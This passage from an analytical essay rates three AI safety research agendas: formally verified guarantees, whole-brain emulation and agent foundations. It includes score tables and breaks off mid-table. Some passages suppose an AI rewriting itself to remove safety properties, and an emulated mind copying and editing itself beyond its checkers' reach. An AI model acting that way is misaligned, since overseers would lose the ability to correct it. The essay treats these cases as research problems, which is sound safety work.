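Software suits formal proof because a remote attacker can only send it bits, and people designed the machine that receives them. But the worst dangers from general AI would reach people through bodies, markets and politics, which nobody designed. Critics object that any proof about these systems applies only to a simplified description of them, and that an adversary will look for whatever the description leaves out.

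Dalrymple and colleagues propose, for example, that an AI could verify that a genetic sequence's risk of harmful use stays below a fixed limit. Verifying this for an unfamiliar virus would require predicting what the virus does inside a human body. In 2022, researchers at the University of Illinois simulated 20 minutes of the life of a single, simplified bacterial cell. A human body has tens of trillions of cells, all far more complicated. The talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* likens such proposals to asking for a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

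Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, two of Dalrymple's co-authors, give the most ambitious reply. They would start from the laws of physics, which are extremely accurate in everyday conditions, and build up from verified chips and sensors to larger systems. Supporters add that engineers can design new systems to be easy to verify, so they don't have to verify existing ones. This is a good answer for a lock or a computer chip but a much less convincing one for a human body. Dalrymple and colleagues concede that a molecule's toxicity depends on facts about cells that nobody can deduce from physics.

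A cautious rule can sometimes replace the prediction. For example, a DNA synthesizer could be built that provably won't make anything on a list of known pathogens. Dalrymple and colleagues count this among the easier near-term projects. It would be well worth having, but it wouldn't stop someone from making a new virus.

They would handle people in a similar way. The model would include a set of things a person might do, rather than a prediction of what she will do, and the AI's plan would have to be safe for every action in the set. Choosing this set is difficult. If it is narrow, somebody will do something outside it. If it includes everything people could do with a piece of medical advice, for example, the verifier may reject all useful advice.

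Proponents' cleverest reply is that an AI can threaten humanity only if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, and that if such planning is possible, accurate enough world models must be possible too. But a guarantee probably requires a much better model than an attack does, because it has to cover every plan in advance, while an attacker needs only one plan that works and can change it along the way.

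Dalrymple and colleagues also point out that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This is an advantage because regulators and outside experts can then challenge them. But explicit assumptions can still be wrong, and people may trust a precise number more than the model behind it justifies.

Correcting a bad model from experience would be very slow. To be 95% confident that a system causes a disaster less than once in 1,000 years, an observer would need about 3,000 years of operation without one, or one year from each of 3,000 identical systems. Powerful AI would also change the world it operates in, so old observations could become unreliable. The full goal therefore scores 0 for feedback. It also scores 0 for its success test, since supporters and skeptics disagree about whether any audit could show that a model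 of the open world is good enough.

### Scores

The remaining features depend mostly on ARIA. Its commitments extend past the first attack reports, but the cybersecurity work would probably stop if ARIA withdrew. Funding for guarantees on general AI ends in late 2027, around the earliest forecast dates for advanced AI and long before any informative result.

ARIA's leadership rates well for the milestone. It has stopped and redirected work, and Ammann's program has attracted 22 theory projects, many from established university groups, to define the languages its tools will use. The way the work is organized also suits the milestone, because separate teams can build separate components. The full goal needs closer coordination, because a change to the world model can force changes to the specification and the proofs. The cancelled £18 million grant would have given one organization the job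 of getting much of this to work together, and nobody seems to have that job now.

| Feature | Verified security component | Guarantees for general AI acting in the world |
|---|---|---|
| Goal definition | 1: ARIA's call describes the result, but there is no evidence that team members would all describe it the same way | 1: A published definition exists, but it accepts anything from a full proof to an estimate that improves with more computing |
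| Maturity of the science | 1: Verified software has resisted attack, but AI-written proofs have mainly succeeded on small tasks | 0: Nobody has produced such a guarantee, even in a simplified open-ended setting |
| Speed of feedback | 2: Proof checkers often respond within minutes, and ARIA plans attack reports every eight weeks | 0: Errors in the model or specification could stay hidden for years |
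| Clarity of the success test | 1: Attackers test each component, but nobody has checked how many flaws they miss | 0: Supporters and skeptics don't accept the same test |
| Funding stability | 1: Money lasts beyond the first results but depends on one funder | 0: Commitments end in 2027, before any informative result |
| Leadership | 2: ARIA has stopped and redirected projects, and outside researchers have joined | 1: Outside researchers have joined, but nobody now directs work toward the full goal |
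| Total out of 12 | 8, with no zeros | 2, with zeros for maturity, feedback, success test and funding |

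## Whole-brain emulation rated

Supporters of whole-brain emulation hope to get a safe AI by copying a mind instead of designing one. People have long experience of judging whom to trust, and an accurate copy of a trustworthy person might stay trustworthy inside a computer. Making the copy takes three capabilities:

1. Recording activity. Researchers measure which neurons fire, and when, in a living animal.
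2. Mapping structure. After the animal dies, they preserve its brain, cut it into slices tens of nanometers thick, image each slice and trace every neuron from one slice to the next. The result is a connectome, a map of the neurons and the synapses between them.
3. Running a model. They write equations for the neurons and synapses, connect them to a simulated or robotic body, and compare the result with the animal.

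Researchers use some of the recordings to set the model's unknown values, such as how easily a neuron fires. They hold back the rest until the model is finished, then test whether it can predict them.

### When is a model an emulation?

Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish an emulation, which matches outputs through the same internal causes, from a simulation, which matches only the outputs. A language model trained on someone's diary is a simulation in this sense.

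This definition of "whole brain" requires a model to include at least 90% of the animal's neurons. Accuracy is a separate question, so a model can qualify as an emulation and still be inaccurate.

Training a model on brain recordings therefore isn't enough to emulate a brain. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) describes a plan to train a model of the human brain on data that scientists will collect over five years. Even if the model predicts brain activity extremely well, it will be a simulation unless it also reproduces the causes of that activity.

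### What researchers can record, map and run

Mapping neurons has become much cheaper. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that reconstructing one neuron cost about $16,500 in the original map of the worm *C. elegans* and about $100 in recent work on larval zebrafish. At $100 each, the roughly 70 million neurons of a mouse would cost $7 billion, and the 86 billion neurons of a human would cost $8.6 trillion. To map a human brain for $10 billion, researchers would have to cut the cost to about 12 cents per neuron. Mammalian neurons are also larger and harder to trace than fish neurons.

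Recording is further behind. Nobody has recorded every spike from every neuron in any animal's brain. The best recordings cover about 80% of a larval zebrafish's brain, but they usually track calcium, which changes too slowly to reveal every spike. In mice, the limit is about a million neurons, or roughly 1% of the brain. Zanichelli and colleagues expect whole-brain recording in mammals to remain extremely difficult for the foreseeable future.

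One proposal is to study small animals to learn how a neuron's structure determines its behavior, then use scans to infer how neurons in larger brains behave. This might work, but it relies on a large extrapolation, and large extrapolations misled several of the weapon designers studied in Project HINDSIGHT.

The field is also tiny. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people work directly on emulation, and that probably no more than 5,000 work on emulation or related topics.

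Progress since their report has mostly been in mapping:

- Fly. In September 2026, Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* announced the publication of a complete map of a male fruit fly's brain and nerve cord. It has over 166,000 neurons, according to Leong (2026), in *Google Mapped A Fruit Fly Brain*. IlSoftware.it's *La mappa del cervello di una mosca ora fa girare DOOM* reports that 262 cell types exist in only one sex and that another 114 exist in both but have different connections.
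- Zebrafish. Janelia's *Fish Fire&Wire* describes a project that recorded a young zebrafish's brain activity and then mapped the same brain, with about 140,000 neurons. Checking the map takes about 35 person-years, and the work isn't finished. Labs with early access have to wait until December 2027 to submit papers.
- Mouse. Nobody has mapped a whole mouse brain. It is about 500 times larger than the cubic millimeter that researchers have mapped in detail, and NIH BRAIN Initiative's *How a Cubic Millimeter of Brain Can Change Neuroscience* expects the work to take many years.

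### Did a company upload a fly?

In March 2026 the startup Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly that walked, groomed itself and ate. Its chief executive, Michael Andregg, announced: "We've uploaded a fruit fly." The essay *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* explains that Eon had connected an existing brain model, by Philip Shiu and colleagues, to an existing virtual body. They worked in a loop:

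1. Something happened to the virtual fly, such as dust landing on its antennae, and this activated the matching sensory neurons in the brain model.
2. The brain model ran for 15 milliseconds.
3. Eon's software read a few hand-picked neurons and turned their activity into a command such as "walk" or "groom".
4. The body's controllers, which already knew how to walk and groom, carried out the command.

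A real fly uses about 15,000 neurons in its nerve cord for the last step, and Eon's model included none of them. A script with three rules (groom if there is dust, eat if there is sugar, otherwise walk) would have produced much the same video. Eon was more careful in its technical post than in its announcement, writing that the results didn't prove that wiring alone could reproduce everything a fly does. Andregg later argued that there are different levels of uploading.

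*The digital sphinx*, by researchers at the University of Washington, showed that a simulated fly's walking is weak evidence that its brain has been copied accurately. The researchers connected a worm's neural wiring to a simulated fly body and trained an artificial network to link the two, and the fly still walked. The paper's peer reviewers agreed that Eon's claim deserved the criticism, but they wanted better controls, such as repeating the experiment with shuffled worm wiring. One reviewer asked how the researchers could have discovered that their model was useless if they hadn't known it from the start.

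Benchmarks now test how well models predict neural activity, but Zanichelli and colleagues say the field still lacks standard evaluation criteria. They want tests that also cover behavior and the effects of switching neurons on or off. In *The risk of "Science by Press Release" in the brain emulation community*, Carboncopies, a foundation that promotes emulation, also called for agreed definitions and measures of success.

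### A fly model with no training

*Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues, 2026) included the kind of control the reviewers wanted. The researchers turned a map of a female fly's brain and nerve cord into an untrained network of 172,433 simple neurons. They then stimulated 15 pathways whose function biologists already know and judged the responses against pass marks they had set in advance. Seven pathways passed, and those seven stopped working when the researchers shuffled the wiring. The sugar result is a little weaker than it looks, because Shiu's team had originally tuned the strength of the synapses so that sugar would trigger feeding.

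Minnick and colleagues next put the network in a virtual fly body and let it search for 32 sources of odor. The fly reached 95% of them, compared with 18% when the wiring was shuffled. However, a hand-written rule did much of the steering by comparing the smell on the fly's left and right, while the network supplied a number for how attractive the smell was. In a smaller test, the fly found none of three sources after the researchers removed the brain region that produces this number. It found all three again when they set the number by hand, so the real wiring clearly helped, but mainly by getting this number right.

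The failures show more about what emulation needs. One neuron failed to trigger the fly's escape jump because in a real fly it works partly through an electrical connection missing from the map. The pathway worked once the researchers added that connection by hand.

The model also had a subtler problem with learning. In a real fly, a smell activates 5 to 10% of the cells that encode odors, but in the model it activated 68%, and those cells kept firing even without a smell. When the researchers simulated a punishment by weakening certain synapses, the simulated fly learned to avoid the odor even if the odor had been absent during the punishment. After they cut one class of connections to 15% of its original strength, the fly learned only when the odor and the punishment came together.

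### Scanning a brain and understanding it

Scanning the brains of flies and small fish now resembles an engineering project. The method works, people can check the traced neurons against the images, and several laboratories have complete maps to improve on. Scanning a mouse brain is still a large extrapolation from this work, but the main risks are probably cost, time and data storage. At the resolution that Zanichelli and colleagues consider, a mouse brain would fill about an exabyte (a billion gigabytes), and a human brain would fill at least 2,000 exabytes. Compression could reduce these sizes, by a factor of 128 in the best case so far.

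Working out which biological details matter is open discovery. An emulation might need to include electrical connections, hormones, the chemicals that change how whole groups of neurons respond, or cells other than neurons. Researchers don't know which of these they can leave out, so they don't know what a scan has to record. If they scan a person's brain and later discover that they needed to record another protein, they can't scan it again, because scanning destroys the brain.

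The rules by which synapses change are even harder to find. Researchers would like to compare a synapse before and after an animal learns something, but a destructive scan can capture it only once. Without these rules, an emulated person might hold a short conversation but couldn't remember it the next day. Meridial, an ARIA-funded team, is working on part of this problem with its microscope for tracking connections in living animals.

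### Would an emulation be trustworthy?

Supporters propose three main uses for emulations. Copies of trusted people could supervise other AI systems or do safety research. An emulated person could gradually become more intelligent and perhaps help protect humanity from AI that doesn't share human values. Researchers could also study an emulation as a working example of those values. The case for emulation is strongest if nobody learns how to give a designed AI good values, because an accurate copy of a person would already have that person's values.

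But small errors could matter a lot. Missing a night's sleep makes it harder to form memories, and some common drugs change people's moods. An emulation with slightly wrong rules for its synapses might resemble a person on a drug that never wears off. Engineers could fill gaps in their knowledge by training parts of the model until it performs well, but those parts might then work differently from anything in a human brain. The more they rely on such training, the weaker the argument that the emulation is safe because it is human.

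Even a perfect copy of a person would live in a situation that no human has faced. She might be able to copy herself and edit her own mind, and she could have far more power than the people checking on her. Being trustworthy in ordinary life is only weak evidence of how she would behave.

Animal experiments could answer part of this. Researchers could teach a mouse a route through a maze, scan its brain and see whether the emulation remembers the route. They could then teach the emulation a new route and compare its progress with that of living mice. These experiments would provide much less evidence about whether a person's values survive for years. Also, after a destructive scan, nobody could compare the emulation with the original.

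### Would it arrive in time?

Human brain emulation probably won't arrive before advanced AI unless AI progress is very slow. Eon wants to emulate a mouse brain within two years, according to TechYes' *No, this is not a fly uploaded to a computer*, but nobody has even mapped one yet.

The physical work alone is enormous. With pixels 10 nanometers across in every direction, a cubic millimeter of brain contains 10¹⁵ of them, and a human brain has a volume of about 1.2 million cubic millimeters. A fast electron microscope images about 200 million pixels per second, so the scan would take:

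1.2 × 10²¹ ÷ (2 × 10⁸) = 6 × 10¹² seconds ≈ 190,000 years

Finishing in a year would therefore take about 190,000 microscopes. Skeptics of emulation think expansion microscopy, which swells the tissue so that ordinary light microscopes can see small details, might reduce this to 16,000, but that figure combines the speed of one existing system with the resolution of another.

Skeptics also estimate that running one human emulation would cost about $40,000 an hour, which seems about right for current hardware. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that each mouse neuron needs 15 to 30 kilobytes of memory. If human neurons need the same, 86 billion of them would fill 16,000 to 32,000 AI chips with 80 gigabytes each. Renting those chips at $2 an hour each would cost $32,000 to $65,000 an hour, or 160 to 320 times as much as a human expert who charges $200 an hour. Chips with more memory or a model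 that leaves out unnecessary detail would lower the cost. A government might pay this much for a few trusted supervisors, but it could hire many living ones for the same money.

Advanced AI could speed up the research, but then emulation would come after the AI it was supposed to make safe. Skeptics think that even with AI's help, preparing tissue, growing neurons for experiments and testing the method on mice would take at least six months, and probably more than a year. Emulation would therefore be most useful if governments paused AI development for long enough to finish the research.

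Suppose a pause has a constant monthly risk h of collapsing, and emulation takes T months to build after the pause starts. If earlier research saves Δ months, the chance that emulation arrives before the pause collapses rises by:

e^(−h(T − Δ)) − e^(−hT)

One skeptical estimate is that $100 million spent now would save 0.3 months out of 12. The gain would then be at most about 0.9 percentage points, before multiplying by the chance that a pause happens at all. The 0.3 months is a guess. More optimistically, if the research saved 10% of the building time, the gain would be at most about 4 points. Early funding helps most if the pause would last about as long as the building work, and adds little if the pause would end almost immediately or last for decades.

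### Could partial progress speed up AI?

Some critics think emulation research does more harm than good. They expect researchers to understand some brain functions, such as learning from a few examples, long before they can copy a whole person. AI companies could use those discoveries without copying human values. If the project then stalled, it would have sped up AI and produced no emulation. Keeping the results secret might prevent this, but probably not for the decades the work could take.

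The danger depends on the kind of research. A wiring map contains relatively little information about how a brain learns, although other people can reuse it quickly. Leong reports that programmers connected the male fly map to the video game *Doom* within days of its release. That was harmless, but the rules by which human synapses change could be much more useful to an AI company. Emulation requires those rules, so a project couldn't avoid the danger by only making maps.

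The harm from emulation research speeding up AI is probably small on average. Companies have built today's AI with little recent help from neuroscience, and emulation is a very small field. One rough estimate is that $100 million of emulation research would bring advanced AI forward by about a day. If the research is too slow to help before advanced AI arrives, it probably won't speed up AI much either. But the harm is very uncertain, because a single important discovery about learning could speed up AI much more.

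### The case for focused teams and long funding

Zanichelli and colleagues want focused research organizations and specialized startups to take on the large engineering tasks, with reliable long-term funding. They have some interest in this recommendation, because Shiu, whose brain model Eon used, co-wrote the report, and they consulted Adam Marblestone, who helped invent focused research organizations.

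The recommendation makes sense for collecting data. If a fish moves during recording, that may spoil the match between its activity and its wiring, so the people who record, scan and model the same animal have to coordinate closely. But the zebrafish project has managed this coordination through a collaboration between Janelia, Harvard and Google, which suggests that a new kind of organization isn't always necessary.

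Startups seem riskier, because investors respond to exciting claims and may not be able to judge them. Central teams are also poorly suited to deciding which biological details matter. A leader who chooses the wrong level of detail could commit everyone to collecting the wrong data. The Human Brain Project had trouble agreeing even on its purpose. It would be better to build shared datasets centrally and pay separate groups to test rival models on them.

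The argument for longer funding is fairly strong, because mapping a whole brain can take many years. Google Research and several universities set out to map 2–3% of a mouse's brain as a step toward mapping all of it. The Transmitter's *Multisite connectome teams lose federal funding as result of Harvard cuts* reports that the university teams lost their federal money for reasons unrelated to the science. Other funders still support mapping. For example, The Transmitter's *Inside a $19 million effort to expand connectome technology* (2026) describes a project to make the technology available across biology. Long-term funding should still include tests that could end it early, such as whether a model can predict the effects of silencing neurons that were not silenced in the experiments used to build it.

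### Scores

The nearest milestone is a model of a small animal that predicts the animal's neural activity and behavior in new experiments. The full goal is a human emulation that is accurate enough, and ready soon enough, to make AI safer. The scores leave out timing. The milestone gets 0 for funding because there is no clear written commitment to build and test a complete emulation, though several funders pay for parts of the work.

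| Feature | Validated emulation of a small animal | Human emulation useful for AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| Goal definition | 1: A published definition exists, but researchers and companies use words such as "emulation" and "upload" differently | 1: The same definition covers humans, but supporters want emulations for different jobs |
| Maturity of the science | 1: Separate groups have used real wiring to reproduce some of a fly's responses, but not the whole animal | 0: Nobody has mapped a whole mammalian brain or found the rules by which its synapses change |
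| Speed of feedback | 1: Researchers can test a fly model on living flies, probably within months, though new maps take longer | 0: Errors in memory or values could take years to appear |
| Clarity of the success test | 1: Benchmarks test predictions of neural activity, but nobody has shown that a good score means a faithful emulation | 0: Supporters and skeptics have no agreed test of whether a person's values survived |
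| Funding stability | 0: Funders support maps and tools, with no clear commitment to a complete emulation | 0: No known commitment lasts until the first informative result |
| Leadership | 1: Outside laboratories have joined the zebrafish project, but nobody directs the whole effort | 0: Nobody has clear authority over a program aimed at this goal |
| Total out of 12 | 5, with a zero for funding | 1, with zeros for everything except goal definition |

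## Agent foundations rated

Researchers in agent foundations want to understand reasoning and goals well enough to design a trustworthy mind. Nobody knows how to do that yet, which is why supporters of emulation want to copy a mind instead. Two problems in agent foundations illustrate how much of the necessary understanding is missing.

### Uncertainty about unproved mathematics

Someone who hasn't worked out the 87,653rd digit of pi should probably put the chance that it's a 7 at about 10%, but ordinary probability theory doesn't allow that answer. If A implies B, the theory requires B to be at least as probable as A. If the digit is a 7, that follows from the rules of arithmetic, so a perfect reasoner has to be as sure of it as she is that 1 + 1 = 2. In effect, the theory assumes that she has already worked out every consequence of what she knows. No real reasoner has, and an AI trying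 to predict what a long program will do has the same problem.

Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, proposed a standard for such reasoners, based on a stock market. All five authors worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which started the agent foundations agenda. The market works like this:

1. Each mathematical statement has a share that pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. The reasoner's probability for the statement is the share's price.
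2. A theorem prover slowly publishes proofs, which settle what some shares are worth.
3. Simple programs act as traders. They see the prices and can buy or sell, but they have to work out their trades quickly (in polynomial time, as computer scientists call it).
4. The reasoner meets the standard if no trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss.

Suppose the reasoner prices a statement at 30 cents and its opposite at 50 cents. A trader can buy both for 80 cents, and one of them has to pay $1, so she makes 20 cents without knowing what the statement means. If the reasoner kept making this mistake, her profits would have no limit, so a reasoner who meets the standard has to stop making it. For the same reason, the price of "this digit of pi is a 7" moves toward 10 cents for late digits that nobody can predict.

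Garrabrant and his co-authors also built a program that meets the standard. Each day it combines the traders into one firm and finds prices at which the firm can gain almost nothing. They proved that any reasoner that meets the standard ends up with consistent beliefs, learns many patterns long before the theorem prover confirms them, and has accurate beliefs about its own beliefs. All of these properties follow from one definition, and researchers had wanted most of them for decades.

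The program is far too slow to use, and no computable formula gives the time it will need to reach high confidence in a given theorem. It also has no way to direct its computation to particular questions, so nobody can focus it on one conjecture.

Another gap is how to reason about impossible cases. In 1993 a mathematician could sensibly discuss what would follow if Fermat's last theorem were false. Once someone had proved the theorem, mathematicians could use ordinary logic to derive any statement from the assumption that the theorem was false. An agent has a similar difficulty when it asks what would happen if it took an action it can prove it won't take.

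### Trusting a changed version of oneself

An advanced AI might be able to rewrite its own code or build a successor, so a safety property is of little use if the AI will want to remove it. Researchers say that a set of properties "tiles" if an agent that has them doesn't want to change them.

Early work considered agents that act only on proofs. Before approving a successor that uses the same logic, such an agent would try to prove that whatever the successor proves is true. But by Löb's theorem, a consistent system of logic can prove "if X is provable in this system, then X is true" only for statements X that it can already prove, so the agent can't trust everything its successor might prove. It could approve a successor with a slightly weaker logic, but then each generation's logic would be weaker than the last.

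In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) avoid this obstacle by studying agents that reason with probabilities. They prove that an agent that chooses its whole plan in advance never strictly prefers to modify itself, as long as its success depends only on what it does, not on how it thinks. They admit this result isn't very satisfying, because an agent that has already planned everything has no later decisions to trust. They want a theorem for an agent that can't predict what its later self will choose.

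They get closer with an agent that makes one decision at a time, but such an agent can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose it must press a green or red button twice, and forgets its first choice in between. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it thinks there is an 80% chance that it presses red the other time, red is worth $4 on average and green only $2, so it will press red, and it might prefer to become a different kind of agent. Demski and colleagues assume that such traps don't occur, which is close to assuming that the agent's decisions are good. They present their results as sketches and say there is a long way to go before anyone can draw significant practical advice from theorems of this kind.

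### What predicts conceptual progress?

A funder might look for four signs that a theoretical field will make progress: precise open problems, results that others can check and reuse, contact with facts that could surprise the researchers, and outside critics.

Even precise problems can take a very long time to solve. Hisano and Sornette (*On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures*, 2012) collected 144 conjectures from Wikipedia, 60 of them settled. The data fitted a constant chance of about 1% a year of being settled reasonably well, which means an average wait of 100 years. Bergal (*Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*) found that half of such conjectures were still open after about 117 years. These figures imply that a famous conjecture has roughly a 6 to 10% chance of being settled in the next ten years.

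Both lists come from what people remember. Conjectures proved within months rarely become famous, so the lists probably overstate the typical wait. People may also forget old unsolved conjectures, which would have the opposite effect. Hisano and Sornette warn that their data are incomplete and the number of mathematicians has grown too much for firm conclusions.

The blog Measure is unceasing (2023) uses a different method, Laplace's rule of succession, under which a problem's chances fall as it gets older. For a problem that has been open for n years, the rule gives:

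chance of a solution within k more years = k ÷ (n + k + 1)

Researchers described the Löb obstacle to self-trust in 2013, so n = 13. With k = 10, the chance is 10 ÷ 24, or about 42%. This is much higher than the constant-rate estimate because the rule allows for the possibility that a young problem is easy, while a constant rate treats all problems as equally hard. Neither method covers problems that nobody has yet stated precisely, which is the usual situation in agent foundations.

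Alan Turing's work in 1936 shows how a precise question can lead to a missing definition. In 1928 David Hilbert and Wilhelm Ackermann had asked for a mechanical procedure that could decide whether any statement in formal logic is valid. Proving that no such procedure exists required a definition of a mechanical procedure. Alonzo Church proposed one, but the logician Kurt Gödel found it unconvincing. Turing started from how a person calculates with pencil and paper, and defined a simple machine that takes the same steps. He proved that no such machine could do what Hilbert and Ackermann had asked for. He also showed that his definition and Church's very different one covered exactly the same calculations. Gödel found Turing's definition convincing, and Turing's idea of a universal machine became part of the theory behind computers.

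Turing's work showed all four signs, but people remember it because he succeeded. In 1867 the physicist William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, suggested that atoms were knotted rings in an invisible fluid. The idea attracted excellent scientists and led to mathematics about knots that others could check and reuse, but it was wrong, and physicists gave it up after a few decades. Correct, reusable mathematics is therefore weak evidence that a theory describes the world. Two cases can't show which sign matters most, but a program seems unlikely to succeed without contact with facts.

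Logical induction does well on checking and reuse. For example, *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) calls it the "crown jewel" of research on logical uncertainty and builds on its market. Agent foundations has had much less contact with facts about real AI systems.

### The 2016 reviews

In 2016 the foundation Open Philanthropy tried to evaluate MIRI's research with help from outside reviewers. MIRI chose five recent papers and results. Four technical advisers, seven computer science professors and a graduate student reviewed those that had been written up, and a member of the foundation's staff spent about 100 hours studying how the agenda related to AI safety.

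The reviewers mostly thought the work was nontrivial but unimpressive. The foundation compared the total output with what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without a supervisor. Its advisers agreed that the agenda was especially unlikely to help if transformative AI arrived within 20 years through deep learning, the method behind today's leading AI models. Paul Christiano, the adviser who had thought about these topics longest, tended to be the most optimistic. The foundation had considered giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years, but gave it $500,000.

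The best-received paper described software that can check proofs about programs that check proofs, and so on to any chosen depth. In Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016), an outside expert estimated that only about 20 people could have started such a project immediately. The expert saw the paper as an important milestone but noted that nobody had tried the method on a program that updates itself. One of the foundation's advisers was impressed by the mathematics but still rated the work less promising than usual for safety, because real AI systems probably won't reason by proving theorems.

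Soares, who ran MIRI, replied on its behalf in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews* (2016). He accepted that real systems would rely on rules of thumb, but argued that a rule of thumb probably won't work well if it approximates a method that doesn't work. That's a good reason to study ideal reasoners, though it doesn't show that engineers will need the theory. They built today's AI models largely by trial and error.

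Soares also agreed that two of the papers weren't compelling on their own. One gave a method for respecting logical relations between statements, and the other a method for learning statistical patterns. The interesting discovery was that the simple versions of the two methods didn't fit together, and attempts to combine them led to logical induction. Only two of the foundation's reviewers had seen that result, because MIRI hadn't written it up yet, so the reviews largely missed the agenda's best work. In 2017 the foundation gave MIRI a much larger grant of $3.75 million over three years, partly because a respected machine-learning researcher had reviewed logical induction very favorably.

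MIRI had predicted that the reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made real progress. If that's right, the reviews are weak evidence of failure. But a field also has a serious weakness if competent outsiders can't tell whether it is making progress. Soares expected progress to become easier to judge once MIRI had a track record of solving problems or failing to solve them.

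### MIRI closes the team

Eight years later, MIRI gave up on the agenda. MIRI (2024) announced that its agent foundations team would leave at the end of June. Soares and MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had sponsored the team, increasingly doubted that such work would produce significant results in time, because AI was advancing so fast. MIRI's leaders considered giving the team a new focus or hosting it as an independent group with its own funding, but decided to part ways.

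MIRI attributed the closure to the deadline and praised the team's research. Its leaders had also lost hope in alignment research more generally. In MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024), they made public communication and policy their top priority because they doubted that anyone would solve the alignment problem in time. The closure is therefore stronger evidence that the theory will be late than that it is wrong. It still counts against the agenda, because MIRI's leaders knew the agenda best and had the most reason to believe in it.

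Abram Demski, one of the researchers who left, wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024) that the decision process and his search for new funding had taken up much of his research time that year. He hadn't secured any by August.

### Work and funding since 2024

The former team and other theorists now work on several separate approaches:

- Demski studies trust at AFFINE, a small organization for agent foundations researchers. According to MATS's *Abram Demski*, a page from a mentoring program, he models human progress in science and philosophy as one logical inductor and AI progress as another, and asks when one should trust the other.
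- Vanessa Kosoy and her group, CoRAL, study agents that are too small to model the whole world. In her approach, infra-Bayesianism, an agent considers a set of possible probabilities and plans for the worst case in the set. ALTER (2024), an Israeli non-profit that has supported her work, reported attempts to apply the approach to quantum physics and to bargaining.
- John Wentworth studies whether different minds will arrive at the same concepts. For example, anyone who wants to predict how a gas behaves will find temperature useful, whatever else they know about its molecules. If human values depend on concepts like this, an AI might learn the same ones.

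ALTER reports that Kosoy's group has funding until about the end of 2027 from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), ARIA and Open Philanthropy. Most individual theorists rely on shorter grants. AISI's Alignment Project is a new source of funding, with £27 million from governments, companies and foundations. AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that the first round drew more than 800 applications from 42 countries, so at most about 7.5% succeeded.

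The winning projects cover fields such as mathematics, learning theory and economics, but AISI doesn't say how many are about the theory of agents. It describes three of the winners. One is an AI system designed to have few goals of its own, and another is meant to make AI training more predictable. In the third, which is the closest to agent theory, economists from Yale and MIT model how an AI system's behavior adapts to its users' preferences and how its memory should work. None of the three is mainly about how an agent should reason about itself. The Alignment Project helps theorists, but it isn't a long-term commitment to this agenda.

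### Can AI-written mathematics help?

AI became much better at research mathematics in 2026, which should help a field that mainly produces theorems. The historical rate of 1% a year may therefore be out of date. How much AI helps depends on whether researchers are stuck on proofs or on definitions.

Agent foundations researchers working on trust are mostly stuck on definitions. The proof about the agent that plans everything in advance takes only a few lines. Demski and colleagues were dissatisfied with the setting and the assumptions, and a faster proof wouldn't have changed that.

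Logical induction is a more hopeful example because its definition came out of technical work. Researchers found that two methods conflicted and looked for something that could do the job of both. An AI that works out a definition's consequences overnight could find more such conflicts. It could also look for counterexamples or identify an assumption that contains most of the conclusion.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that each attempt takes a researcher six months. If she spends one month inventing a definition and five working out its consequences, an AI that works out the consequences instantly makes her six times as fast. If she spends five months on the definition and one on the consequences, the same AI makes her only 1.2 times as fast.

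More theorems could also make the field look healthier than it is. A proof checker will accept a correct proof about a useless definition, just as a fast drug screen can select the wrong compounds. Researchers could ask an AI to judge the definitions too, but if the theory is about when people should trust AI, they would need another way to check the AI's judgment. AI-written mathematics therefore considerably improves the chance of proving a theorem, but improves the chance of a useful theory less.

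### Early confusion or a stalled field?

Researchers in agent foundations can reasonably defend low scores by arguing that they can't state the goal precisely until they understand what they are confused about. Soares describes their method as imagining how to build a safe AI with practically unlimited computing power, then working on whatever they couldn't do even in principle. Turing's problem would also have scored badly in 1935, when there was no accepted definition of a procedure. Like the case against fixed objectives, this defense supports patience with open-ended research.

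A field that is going nowhere could use the same defense, though, so a funder needs evidence that would come out differently in the two cases:

- Definitions converge. Church and Turing started from different ideas and ended up with the same set of calculations. There is no comparable agreement yet between the approaches of Demski, Kosoy and Wentworth.
- Problems get closed. Researchers solve them or show why they were badly posed. Logical induction closed a large part of one problem, but the question of impossible cases still has no generally accepted answer.
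- Later results use earlier ones. Demski's use of logical inductors to study trust is an encouraging sign.
- The theory predicts something about a real AI system that people without the theory wouldn't have expected. This would be the strongest evidence, and there is little of it so far.

On this evidence, the field has kept progressing since 2016, but slowly. A funder could ask each group to write down which result it expects within two years and what would make it drop its approach. A group whose predictions keep failing without it learning why has probably stalled.

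### Scores

The nearest milestone is a theorem that solves one of the agenda's stated problems, such as self-trust for an agent that can't predict its later choices. The full goal is a theory that guides engineers in building safe AI. Researchers can find an error in a proof within days, but they take longer to find out that a definition is wrong. Demski drafted his first paper on trust in 2024 and published a more realistic treatment of self-modification in 2025, so the milestone scores 1 for feedback.

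| Feature | Proof of a stated theorem | A theory that guides the building of safe AI |
|---|---|---|
| Goal definition | 1: Papers say what a self-trust theorem should do, but researchers can disagree about which assumptions are acceptable | 0: No document says what the finished theory would contain |
| Maturity of the science | 1: Outside researchers have built on logical induction, but self-trust results cover only simplified cases | 0: No such theory has yet guided the design of a working AI system |
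| Speed of feedback | 1: Finding a flaw in a definition can take about a year | 0: Researchers may not learn for many years whether engineers can use the theory |
| Clarity of the success test | 1: Everyone accepts a correct proof, but it doesn't show that the definitions fit real agents | 0: Supporters and skeptics have no agreed test of whether the theory makes AI safer |
| Funding stability | 1: One group has money until about the end of 2027, but many theorists rely on short grants | 0: No known commitment lasts until the theory could guide engineers |
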